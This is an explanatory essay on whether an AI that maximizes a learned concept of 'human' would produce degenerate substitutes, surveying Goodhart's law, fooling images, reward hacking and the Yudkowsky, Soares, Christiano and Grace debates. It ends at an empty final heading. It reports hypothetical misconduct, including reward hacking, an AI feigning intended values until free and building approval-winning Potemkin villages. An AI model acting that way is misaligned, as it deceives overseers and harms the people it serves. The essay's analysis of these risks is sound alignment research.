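# What maximizing a learned concept of "human" produces, and what that says about an AI that cares a little about people

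## The question and the ideas it needs

Machine-learning systems learn concepts from examples rather than from written definitions. To make a program that recognises people in photographs, engineers feed labelled photographs to a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure adjusts those numbers until the outputs match the labels. The trained network's way of telling people from everything else is its learned concept of a human. This concept can agree with the ordinary one on nearly every photograph anyone has taken and still differ from it in other cases.

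The difference could matter if an AI system ever came to want things in terms of such a concept. Suppose a system far more capable than any person had picked up a slight preference for human beings or human flourishing from the human writing and images in its training data, along with much stronger preferences for other things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the hope that this would be enough is an illusion. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a generous version of the hope, in which an AI that spent even a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want" would leave humanity rather well off. One argument on their side of the debate is that whatever best fits an AI's learned concept of a human would not be a human. This seems testable, since anyone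 can search for the input that one of today's networks scores highest and look at it.

### The inference in steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI has a learned concept of humans.
2. It gives that concept some weight, perhaps a very small one, when it decides what to do.
3. It can build almost anything that physics allows, so the people now alive are one option among an enormous number.
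4. It therefore builds whatever scores best on the concept, within the resources it is willing to spend.
5. What scores best is a degenerate object: something that scores at least as high as a real person but that people would not call a person.

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how an AI could go from wanting something to building the best instance of it. They imagine an AI that likes symmetry. Humans are bilaterally symmetrical, but the atoms in a human body could be made into more symmetrical things. Even if the AI had such an odd notion of symmetry that it ranked humans very high, the humans alive today would not be the most symmetrical ones possible. The AI could clone the most symmetrical human, or engineer more symmetrical ones, and store them wherever storage took the fewest resources.

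That argument is about preferences that humans satisfy by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the case of an AI that specifically cares about people's welfare, which the five steps cover. If the AI's preferences include "people" as a learned concept, that concept may have its own best instance, and actual people may be no closer to it than they were to perfect symmetry.

The supplement also lists ways a slight preference could go wrong without producing a degenerate object. An AI might count all life forms nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, or it might digitise human brains and leave them in a simulation. These outcomes arise because a phrase like "free people getting what they want" is loose. The last of the five steps is a narrower claim about the shape of learned concepts, so experiments can provide evidence about it.

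### Scores, and how to raise them

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. An input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. For each category, the network computes a score s(x) for how well the input fits. Most classifiers then apply an operation called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. This gives each category a confidence between 0 and 1, which estimates how probable that category is given the input. The confidences add up to 1 even when the input resembles none of the categories.

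Training changes the network and leaves the examples alone. Gradient ascent on an input does the reverse. The network stays fixed, and a program repeatedly applies the rule

x ← x + η∇s(x)

The gradient, ∇s(x), lists how fast the score would rise if each number in the input went up a little. The program moves every number in the direction that raises the score, with the step size η controlling how far, then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. The training examples do not appear in the rule.

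A toy detector with invented numbers shows where this can lead. It measures two features of an object: how face-like its front is (x₁) and how speech-like its sounds are (x₂), on scales that run from 0 to 1 across everything in the training data. Typical people sit at (0.8, 0.7) and typical non-people at (0.2, 0.3). Training has arrived at the linear score

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.5

which gives the typical person 1.7 and the typical non-person −1.7. If the only other category has a fixed score of 0, then 1.7 works out at about 85 percent confidence that the object is human.

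The gradient of this score is (3, 4) everywhere. With η = 0.1, each step adds 0.3 to the first feature and 0.4 to the second, which raises the score by 2.5. One step from the typical person leads to (1.1, 1.1), already outside the range of the training data, with a score of 4.2 and a confidence of 98.5 percent. Ten steps lead to (3.8, 4.7), with a score of 26.7 and a confidence within three parts in a trillion of certainty. At that point the object's sounds are nearly five times as speech-like as those of the most articulate speaker in the data, and no training example shows what such an object is. After a hundred steps the score is 251.7, and because the score is linear, it will keep rising for as long as the program runs.

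Many real networks, though not linear overall, become linear far from their training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, a very common component that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each, and the outermost regions extend to infinity. If almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters one of these outermost regions and stays there, and the network's confidence in some category then tends to 1.

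The theorem gives the inference only limited support. It guarantees high confidence in some category, which need not be "human". It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values cannot, so Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images. The behaviour also depends on the network's design. Radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to the training examples, return to roughly equal confidence in every category far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one suitably constructed category prevents runaway confidence in ordinary networks as well.

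### Failure without an opponent

When people optimize a measure that stands in for what they want, the measure tends to stop tracking that goal. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide it into four kinds of failure, two of which matter here.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different aims exploits the measure. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of aspiring professional basketball players who lie about their height. Extremal Goodhart happens without any deception, when the measure reaches values at which its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Within the ordinary range of heights, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim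 and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The learned relation may have been a simplification that was good enough within the observed range, as in the toy detector, or the world may work differently beyond that range, so that even a correct relation stops applying.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a mathematical example in which the problem remains even in a bounded world. A proxy and a goal are positively correlated, with a bell-shaped distribution, but only points within a distance n of the centre are possible. Someone draws k points at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. As k grows, the selected point at first improves on both the proxy and the goal. As k goes to infinity, it approaches the edge, where the proxy equals n and the goal equals zero. In that limit, the choice depends only on the boundary of what is possible, and the correlation has no effect. An AI that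 can build almost anything is in the position of someone drawing with a very large k.

The inference needs the extremal kind, because nobody is trying to mislead the AI about what a human is. This affects which experiments support it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misjudges it. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) mentions an attack that can make a classifier label a daisy as a jaguar by altering about 2 percent of the pixels, near the border of the picture. The attacker wants a high score for "jaguar" on a picture that contains no jaguar. An AI acting on its concept of a human would want only the high score, and would accept a real human if that scored highest. Adversarial examples therefore establish that learned concepts contain errors, but those errors may be so rare that only a search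 for errors would find them.

Still, a plain search for high scores tends to find errors to some degree, because an overestimate raises the score as well as a real resemblance does. In reward hacking, systems score highly in ways their designers did not intend. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a consensus from a decade of work on the problem that the gap between the proxy score and the designers' goal widens with optimization pressure, and that this gap is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer's intent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that strong optimization produces kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and that superficial signs of quality dominate the scores of such outputs.

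If a learned score stayed within some small amount ε of people's own judgment for every possible input, the input with the highest learned score would be within 2ε of the best one by people's judgment. Maximizing the score can therefore go badly wrong only if the error is large for some input the search can reach. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that such a failure is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimization, since milder outcomes depend on narrow conditions, and that nobody can tell beforehand where optimization will start to fail. Their argument is about objectives and developers' intentions in general, so it does not settle whether a particular concept, learned from a great many examples of people, has a large error within the search's reach.

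*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimization that should be avoidable. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that the option leaves the domain in which the proxy was learned. This is good advice for someone who knows that the proxy stands in for something else. But an AI that values only what its learned concept picks out has no further goal to fall short of, so it would have no reason to see over-optimization as a mistake.

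### What "pushing hard" can mean

"Optimizing hard for humans" can mean at least three procedures: finding the highest score, finding whatever is easiest to produce above a threshold, or drawing a typical sample. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that separates them. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt, two common ones that each appear 49 percent of the time and a rare one that appears 2 percent of the time. The true acceptability of the common answers is 0.9 and 0.6, and that of the rare answer is 0.4. A flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, in the same order, because it mixes acceptability with a spurious quality that the rare answer has a lot of. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks informative in ordinary use.

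Maximizing the reward selects the rare answer, which is the worst one. Drawing a typical sample gives one of the common answers 98 times in 100, with an average acceptability of about 0.74. Accepting anything that scores at least 0.6 allows both the best answer and the worst, so the result is whichever is easier to produce.

Most of the image experiments in this debate search for the highest-scoring images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that a classifier labelled with over 99 percent confidence but people could not recognise. They selected these "fooling images" only for their score, not for being unrecognisable, so the failure is extremal rather than adversarial. Studies of reward models, networks that learn from human judgments to score the outputs of other models, provide the same type of evidence for text. *The Veto Variable*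 (2026) cautions that the best-known of these studies, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, measured true quality with another model in place of human judges.

The threshold version may be closer to the situation of an AI that cares only a little. A system that devotes few resources to humans has a reason to look for whatever takes the least to make and still counts as one. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with poultry farming includes both kinds of search. Breeding for meat is a search for a high score, and it has produced chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk. Factory farms are crowded because farmers look for the cheapest conditions in which a hen will still lay.

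In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) in effect ran a threshold search on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their procedure blanked out pixels in a photograph, keeping those that mattered most to the network, until it had a minimal set that still produced at least 99 percent confidence. On average this set was less than 5 percent of the image, and it looked like nonsense to people. When they kept exactly 5 percent of the pixels in every test image, the networks were on average slightly more confident than on the full images. The pixels that worked were also specific to each network. One network classified images reduced to its own chosen pixels with 94.8 percent accuracy, but another of the same design, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified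 those images with only 25.8 percent accuracy. The search minimized only the number of pixels and always began from a real photograph. The experiment therefore shows how little of a photograph a classifier needs to reach the threshold, but it is weaker evidence about which qualifying object would take the fewest resources to make if the search could start anywhere.

Generative models, which are networks trained to produce new examples resembling their training data, provide evidence about typical samples. When such a model generates a convincing face, it samples from the region where training examples were plentiful. The result shows that the model has learned what faces are usually like, but it doesn't show what would score highest.

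An agent can also optimize a proxy only partway. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses an agent with adjustable optimization pressure. As the pressure increases, the agent's choices move from near a baseline distribution of behaviour towards the outright maximum of the proxy. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, a sufficiently capable agent at the highest pressure causes a catastrophe and would have done better to ignore the proxy. If the pressure is low enough, there is some proxy that improves on the baseline, however little information it carries.

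## The case that the highest-scoring human is not a human

The prediction that an AI would fill the world with caricatures of whatever it had learned to value predates the image classifiers that people now use to test it. It began with a disagreement over a 2001 article, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, in which Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested giving machines an innate emotion of "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as emotional values, so that human happiness would reward their behaviour.

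Yudkowsky (2008) criticised the idea in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* that was circulating in draft by 2006. He expected Hibbard's AI to fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular smiley-faces". If the AI values a certain arrangement of eyes and mouth, it can make one from a few atoms, with far fewer resources than a living person requires.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) protested that Yudkowsky had mistaken reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to act in ways that earn rewards, for one particular kind of neural network. He wrote that reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. He also thought the predicted outcome was absurd, because anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognizes human expressions more accurately than any living person. Such a system, he argued, would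 "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley-faces.

### Fooled or indifferent

The best-known answer to Hibbard is that the AI could fully understand that its designers had wanted happy people and still make smiley-faces, because those were what it wanted. In a later paper, Yudkowsky wrote that Hibbard still found it self-evident that no superintelligence would be "stupid" enough to misinterpret its code in this way. He added that calling an action stupid often amounts to saying that it ranks low in one's own preferences, which the machine need not share.

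Hibbard's own account of reinforcement learning makes this answer easier to accept. If an AI's motives are separate from its means, improving the means does not correct the motives. Human appetites are an example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate in ways that helped them leave descendants, but as *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* points out, people did not end up wanting whatever food they believe will serve that purpose. They want ice cream, frozen rather than melted, and learning why the appetite evolved does not remove it. The essay predicts that minds produced by training will likewise care about "correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways".

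But Hibbard had made a claim about the recogniser as well as the intelligence of the machine using it. If the hard-wired recogniser gave molecular smiley-faces a low score, the AI would have no reason to make them, whether or not it cared about its designers' intentions. To answer this, Yudkowsky had to argue that training would produce a recogniser with the wrong boundaries.

Readers have since disagreed about which of the two arguments Yudkowsky meant. In a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one side said the problem had always been getting an AI to care about what people valued, since it would obviously come to know what that was. The other side pointed to his 2008 statement that the real problem is "one of communication", which suggests that the AI would have the wrong goal because nobody had managed to teach it the right one. A defender of Yudkowsky suggested that timing connects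 the two arguments. An AI may eventually understand goodness very well, but by then it may be too capable for anyone to change its goals. On that account, a good learned concept helps only if the AI acquires it while people can still use it to set the AI's goals.

### What finite examples leave open

In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, which contains the remark about communication, Yudkowsky answers Hibbard's claim about accuracy. He begins with a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network also correctly classified another 100 photographs that they had kept out of the training. The Pentagon then ran its own tests, and the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had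 learned to recognise the weather.

The standard way to measure a network's accuracy is to test it on photographs it has never seen. In the story, this test fails because the new photographs share the accidental pattern of the old ones. Past accuracy gives a statistical guarantee only if future cases come from the same source as the training cases. Even if a recogniser beat every living person on every smile ever filmed, that would not guarantee its accuracy on objects nobody has built.

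The essay also counts how many categories fit a given set of examples. Two pixels, each black or white, can form four images. A category is a decision about which of the four belong to it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible categories. Labelling one image rules out half of them, and it takes labels for all four to leave only one. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and the number of possible categories is 2 raised to that number. Each label still halves the number of categories that remain. A learner that favours no category over another would therefore need a label for every possible image to identify the intended category.

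Real learners favour some generalisations over others, and this inductive bias determines how a network extends a category beyond its examples. Yudkowsky imagines an AI trained with three smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. After becoming a superintelligence, it encounters a new smile, some galaxies, some nanofactories and two molecular smiley-faces. At least two categories fit the training data equally well: one includes only the new smile, and the other also includes the two smiley-faces. The AI's inductive bias determines which category it adopts, but the correct one is whichever the people who labelled the examples wanted.

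A person rejects the smiley-face at once, but Yudkowsky thinks that judgment depends on values nobody needed when labelling photographs. He compares the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support became the subject of a public dispute. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks whether switching off her life support was murder, because none of them was on life support and sorting them did not involve the considerations that matter in her case. Adding the smiley-face to the training data as a negative example would solve that one case, but people have not imagined most of the borderline cases a superintelligence could create.

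The counting argument is valid, but it applies to every category, including those that networks learn well. There are as many possible boundaries for "car" as for "smile", and networks still recognise cars in new photographs. So the number of possible boundaries does not by itself show that a network will learn a bad one. The essay also underestimated how much a network can learn from examples. It mocked the idea of making a chess program by running a neural network over winning and losing games. Less than a decade later, DeepMind's AlphaGo included a network trained on human games and then by playing against itself. Without any look-ahead search, that network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

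The remaining claim is about particular concepts. A defender of Yudkowsky in the LessWrong discussion conceded that AIs would learn a robust concept of a car, but denied this for happiness and goodness, which depend on much more of how people see the world. "Human" seems to fall between them. It behaves much like "car" when applied to photographs of people, but people would have to argue about what they value before they could agree on whether a digitised brain, or a body engineered to have no wishes, is human.

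The essay also describes a failure that can happen even when the learned concept is accurate. Suppose Hibbard's AI had learned a concept that covered exactly the expressions he would call smiles. While the AI was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it had its own nanotechnology, Yudkowsky writes, it would tear off someone's face, fix it in a lasting smile and make copies of it. The copies would be real smiles by Hibbard's own standard, and the mistake would be in the goal of producing smiles. The equivalent failure with people would be an AI that has an accurate concept of a human body and makes living bodies, but takes no interest in their lives. An experiment that looked for degenerate objects would find nothing wrong with this AI's concept.

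In 2004 Hibbard revised the proposal so that expressions of human agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the AI would still make copies, but now of whatever its own concept counted as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

### From smiley-faces to a test

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about machines that nobody could build at the time, and had no trained network to examine. The argument got its first experimental material when researchers found that neural networks misjudge slightly altered pictures. "Goodhart's curse" is the tendency of a powerful optimizer to find the places where its estimate of value is most mistaken. In *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, Sören Mind (2017) supposed that an AI estimated value with a neural network that takes in the state of the world. The AI could then change the world in whatever way raised the network's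 output, which Mind called "just the standard problem of adversarial examples". He inferred that the curse would generally apply wherever adversarial examples could be made.

A LessWrong comment on a post by Katja Grace questioned that step. Grace, an AI researcher, doubted that a small error in describing human values would mean losing everything. The commenter applied the distinction between adversarial and extremal Goodhart, suggesting that the dramatic errors revealed by adversarial examples may turn up only when an adversary looks for them, "in which case we are fine."

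The commenter then proposed searching for the image that most strongly triggers a classifier's "cat" category and checking whether it looks like a cat to people. If it does, then by analogy a utopia designed to a machine's learned standard should also be pretty good. The commenter suspected that the answer was already known to be no. An article on feature visualization, the technique of making images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network, reported that simple optimization yields noise and meaningless fine patterns. The commenter admitted not knowing enough machine learning to be sure that this settled the question.

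The proposal improves on Mind's argument because it names a result that would count against the pessimistic view, but it depends heavily on an analogy between a picture of a cat and a utopia. A picture has a fixed number of pixels and a utopia is a whole world, so success with cats would be weak evidence about utopias. Failure would be more informative, because "cat" is a simple category with many examples. If the picture that a network scores highest as a cat is noise, it is hard to be confident about the best instance of something as contested as human flourishing.

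Soares made the same point in 2022. Grace had observed that image generators produce convincing human faces and rarely omit the nose. Soares replied that the revealing picture would be the "maximally-facelike image". His challenge makes most sense for a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. A participant in the discussion took Soares to mean the image that the discriminator would score highest, since the discriminator evaluates images while the generator produces things that commonly occur. The participant had not tried this, but predicted an image at least as strange as those of DeepDream, a program known for filling photographs with hallucinatory eyes and animals. They also expected the generator's faces to become strange if engineers kept training it after they stopped training the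 discriminator.

That second prediction has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. In one common design, a network called the actor chooses actions and another called the critic estimates how good the results will be. People's feedback keeps the critic accurate. If the feedback stops, the critic no longer improves, and further training can push the actor towards behaviour that the critic overrates. Another participant argued that engineers avoid searching for the image that the discriminator scores highest because they know it would look unrealistic, and took this as support for Soares.

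The face challenge is less direct than the cat test because a discriminator learns to separate photographs from the generator's current output, and may never have had to learn what distinguishes a face from a lamp. Its highest-scoring image could look wrong because "real photograph" is a different concept from "face". A classifier trained to tell people from other things would be a fairer test.

### A slight preference for people

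None of these arguments was originally about an AI that cares only a little. Soares comes closer in *But why would the AI kill us?*, although his post is mainly about an AI that is indifferent to people. He considers the objection that people still keep horses even though they no longer need them. He agrees that they do, because some people enjoy having horses around. An AI that enjoyed having humans around would also spare them, if it enjoyed them more than "whatever plethora of puppets it could build by disassembling your body". Liking humans is therefore not enough if the AI could use the same atoms to make something it likes better.

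Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, objected in the comments that the post had passed over the main issue. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for human survival would be enough for it to spare them, and he saw many plausible ways for an AI to acquire one. Soares replied that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he did not count building an optimized imitation of them as a case in which it "doesn't kill us". They therefore disagreed less about whether the AI would have a slight preference than about what that preference would be for. Soares says in the post itself that giving an AI even slight concern for people that survives great capability and the AI's own reflection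 would be nearly as difficult as aligning it completely.

A longer answer to Christiano, posted on the same forum, describes how the substitution could happen. An AI may start out valuing a concept of a human, or of being nice. As it grows more capable, it can analyse that concept into parts, keep the parts it values, and recombine them with others into something that scores as well or better. One example is a man who loves his country's culture. If he could rewrite every detail of it, he would keep what he loved and change much of the rest, and the result might appal compatriots who had loved the old culture for other reasons. Dog lovers might likewise make dogs more obedient and less messy, and some might prefer an easily reprogrammed robot.

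The author admits that most people, even with godlike power, would not take their friends apart and reassemble them more attractively. This kind of caring attaches to particular individuals and leaves them as they are. The author expects AIs to lack it, because human care for others developed over thousands of years, during which people who were badly cared for pushed back and had some power to make others listen. No known training method would give an AI that much correction. That is a reasonable guess, but it shifts the argument away from the shape of a learned concept. If an agent can care the way friends do, then having a concept with a strange maximum does not commit it to building that maximum.

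The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reaches a similar conclusion, but it argues from interference by the AI's other preferences and from the many things that caring about people could mean. It doesn't appeal to fooling images or to what a classifier scores highest.

Suppose an AI's overall preference is O + εH, where H measures how well free people are getting what they want, O covers everything else, and ε is a very small weight. In the hopeful picture, as O approaches saturation, further resources add almost nothing to it, so εH starts to matter and people receive their small share. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that getting human-like values partly into an AI is different from getting them in fully with a low weight. Training might produce O + εH′, where H′ agrees with H in the situations that occur during training but differs elsewhere, and H′ would still differ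 from H after O saturated.

The interference comes from O, the AI's other preferences, which will usually favour some kinds of people over others. If H′ scores humanity as it is and an edited version equally, O determines which one the AI chooses. Even if H′ scores the unedited version slightly higher, O outweighs that difference when ε is small enough. A weaker preference for humans therefore gets people less and also protects them less against alteration. The supplement compares this to conservationists, who want to preserve nature but might, if they could, remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agony. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them.

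H′ could take many forms. An AI might grant any wish within an energy budget, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let them change while steering the changes towards its own tastes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, since they mostly expect an AI would not pick up the preference at all. They call the right kind of caring "a small, narrow target". They think someone could hit it in principle, for example by building an AI that wants to do what people mean, but they do not believe present training methods can.

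The people in most of these scenarios are alive and recognisably human, but badly governed or altered. If a network's highest-scoring human turned out to be an ordinary person, that would remove one worry about H′ but not these others. Finding noise instead would not show that the supplement is right about interference.

### Which premises experiments could check

Experiments can't settle some parts of the case. The number of possible categories is a matter of mathematics, whether an edited person still counts as human is partly a question about values, and no existing system can show what an AI would want in the limit of capability. The following premises, however, are claims about how trained systems behave.

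- **Networks extend the same examples in different ways.** Researchers can train several networks on the same photographs and compare their scores for objects unlike any in the data.
- **A search for a high score, with no intention to deceive, finds things that people reject.** This is the cat test. It needs a search that aims only at the score, and people to judge what comes out.
- **Better training does not remove the problem.** The same search can be repeated on networks that are larger, have seen more data or have practised on misleading inputs.
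- **Understanding what people meant does not make a system pursue it.** An experimenter could reward an agent through a flawed detector and see whether it exploits flaws that it can correctly describe.
- **Strong preferences reshape the objects of weak ones.** An agent could receive a large reward for one thing and a small one for keeping something else in existence, and the experimenter could check what condition the second thing ends up in.
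- **An agent that values a category looks for its best possible member.** The alternative is that it protects the members that already exist, as people do with their friends, and an experiment could offer it the choice.

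## The case that maximizing a detector is the wrong test

The cat test and Soares's face challenge both judge a learned concept by the highest-scoring input a search can find. Critics think a network can represent faces or people accurately even if its detector gives a top score to some freakish input. They also doubt that an AI that cared a little about people would search for that input.

### Noses and boredom

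Soares issued his challenge in response to Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists gaps she sees in the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. One claim she disputes is that value is fragile, meaning that an AI with nearly human values would still create a future worth almost nothing. Yudkowsky had defended this claim by imagining human values with one part missing. His *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of important human qualities. He wrote that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value. An AI that cared about everything except boredom might find the best possible moment and repeat it forever.

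Grace replies that this shows only that value does not survive having one of its components set to zero. Faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But a network trained on photographs of faces does not leave out the nose. She shows eight faces, not selected for quality, from This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated portraits, and says that almost none of the site's faces are obviously misshapen. She once saw a face made of neon green goo, but guesses that developers could make such failures very rare if they wanted to.

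Grace writes that a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan for AI in 2009, when Yudkowsky made the argument, and that people kept his conclusion after machines began to learn from examples instead.

Grace applies this to values by supposing that training leaves some distance, d, between an AI's values and the human values it was meant to learn. She argues that d need not be zero, because people's values differ, and even one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, its control of the future would be no worse in expectation than control by some other human. People also seem to learn their values partly from examples, so the errors of machine learning may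 be about as large as the ordinary differences between people, and more data should shrink those errors. Grace takes the faces as a rough indication of how small d could be. If an AI learned her values as well as networks have learned faces, she finds it plausible that it would carry them out better than she does.

She allows for one large exception. Training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on quite different ones. In that case d could be almost anything, and good training data would not prevent this.

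The faces are good evidence that learned concepts don't drop essential parts, but weaker evidence about d. A distance between two sets of values can be the average gap over typical cases or the largest gap in any case, and realistic samples show only that the average is small. A generator that produces green goo once in every ten thousand attempts is still excellent. But if an optimizer's score for faces ranked that goo above every real face, the optimizer would produce goo every time.

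### Sampling and searching

The discussion under Grace's post centred on this difference. One participant thought it was confused to ask a network for the most face-like image. They wrote that a machine-learning researcher would take this to mean the image at the point where the generator's probability is most concentrated. The generator in a generative adversarial network turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Each number comes from a bell curve centred on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros, though that list need not produce the most probable picture. The participant posted the picture that StyleGAN2-ADA, a network of this type, produces from all zeros, and described such results as perfectly normal human faces. They acknowledged that Soares might instead mean the image that a discriminator or classifier scores highest, but asked why that mattered when nobody uses the networks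 that way.

A defender of Soares answered that someone who wants to write a really good essay has no use for the most probable one. The defender said that a language model's most probable essay is a single word or, after a correction for length, the same word repeated. The writer needs a reliable sense of what makes an essay good, and an AI that chooses actions for their results needs the same kind of judgment.

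The participants then restated Grace's analogy in terms of two functions. One turns random numbers into realistic faces. The other takes a description of a possible future and returns a number for how good a person would think it. Grace's defenders argued that since networks had learned the face function so well, they could probably learn the value function too. The defender of Soares agreed about the faces but thought the inference failed because a value function, unlike a face generator, is meant to pick out the futures it scores highest, so it must stay accurate when its scores are used to choose among futures.

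One of Grace's defenders replied that sampling and scoring can work together. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. A second network can steer the process by estimating how well the emerging image fits a description. In the simplest version, the combined system draws images with probability

p(x | fits) ∝ p(x) · p(fits | x)

Here p(x) is how common the image x is among the model's unsteered outputs, and p(fits | x) is the second network's confidence that x matches the description. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To be a likely output under steering, an image needs both a high score from the second network and a reasonable chance of occurring without steering.

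To illustrate how much protection this gives with invented numbers, suppose ordinary faces make up nearly all of the unsteered outputs and receive a confidence of 0.9, while freakish images make up one billionth of them and receive a confidence of 1. A search for the highest score always selects a freakish image. The combined system draws one about once in 900 million attempts. Engineers can give the second network more influence by raising its confidence to a power w. At w = 197, freakish images and ordinary faces become about equally common, and at w = 300 nearly every image is freakish. The same defender of Grace acknowledged a similar effect in systems that use diffusion to make plans, where giving the scoring network more influence produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

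The defender of Soares conceded that staying close to typical images keeps the results realistic, and that without this constraint the method produces "terrible nightmare images". But the constraint sacrifices quality to keep images typical. Little quality is lost with faces, which are common in the training data. The defender predicted that if engineers trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then used a classifier to steer it towards faces, good ones would be very hard or impossible to get. They also thought most good futures would look strange to people today, so a planner that stayed close to the familiar could not reach them.

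In reply, the defender of Grace suggested retraining the planner on its own results so that it would gradually learn to do new things. The defender also pointed out that people have little difficulty planning strange futures. But retraining also changes what the planner treats as typical. If its score is slightly wrong, each round could lead the planner to make more of the errors that the score favours, and the constraint would protect less against them.

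Grace's side also conceded that searching for a discriminator's highest score works badly on its own, because a discriminator learns where the boundaries of a category lie, which is not enough information to make realistic images. When another defender of Soares predicted that a harder search against a face discriminator would give "something horrifying", the reply was "Sure you could do that, but people usually don't". The two sides therefore expected much the same result from the experiment, but disagreed about whether the experiment resembles anything a powerful AI would do.

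Soares's side expected it would, because a system that reproduces its training data cannot by itself do better than the people who produced the data. To go further, developers would need something like reinforcement learning, which pushes a system towards higher scores. They also worried about more than badly learned detectors. One of them argued that even if perfectly conscientious people judged every outcome, an AI that optimized for their approval could learn to build Potemkin villages, which look good to the judges but aren't.

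Another participant thought that Soares's challenge missed Grace's point. Grace had argued that learned models of faces don't leave out anything important, not that discriminators or classifiers could withstand a determined search. Progress in machine learning supports her claim even if robust judges of faces remain very hard to build. The participant was also unsure that alignment requires a judge that no optimizer could exploit.

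A good model of faces does differ from a robust judge of faces. An AI that used its concept of a human to recognise the people around it and leave them alone would mostly need the good model. It would need the robust judge if it compared everything it could build and chose whatever scored highest. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has argued that an agent doesn't have to search for whatever its own evaluator rates highest.

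Elsewhere in her post, Grace gives a more general reason to doubt that AIs will search this way. An exact maximizer always takes the action that its values and beliefs rate best, which requires more computation than any physical system can do. Real systems can at most pursue their goals less consistently, and Grace calls these pseudo-agents. As an extreme case, she imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The robot might reliably tidy a house, but it would not look for strange new ways to tidy. She also expects buyers to avoid strong maximizers if small mistakes in stating a goal lead to bad results, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means.

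She does not claim that this rules maximizers out. Some goals are easier to achieve with a system that plans and seizes opportunities, and a system that notices inconsistencies in its own preferences has a reason to remove them. She thinks how far these pressures would push an AI is an empirical question that the standard argument doesn't settle. Her robot example therefore weakens the inference that an AI with a concept will build the best instance of it, but an AI able to remake the world would probably be much better than the robot at finding new ways to get what it wants.

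### Kindness that asks first

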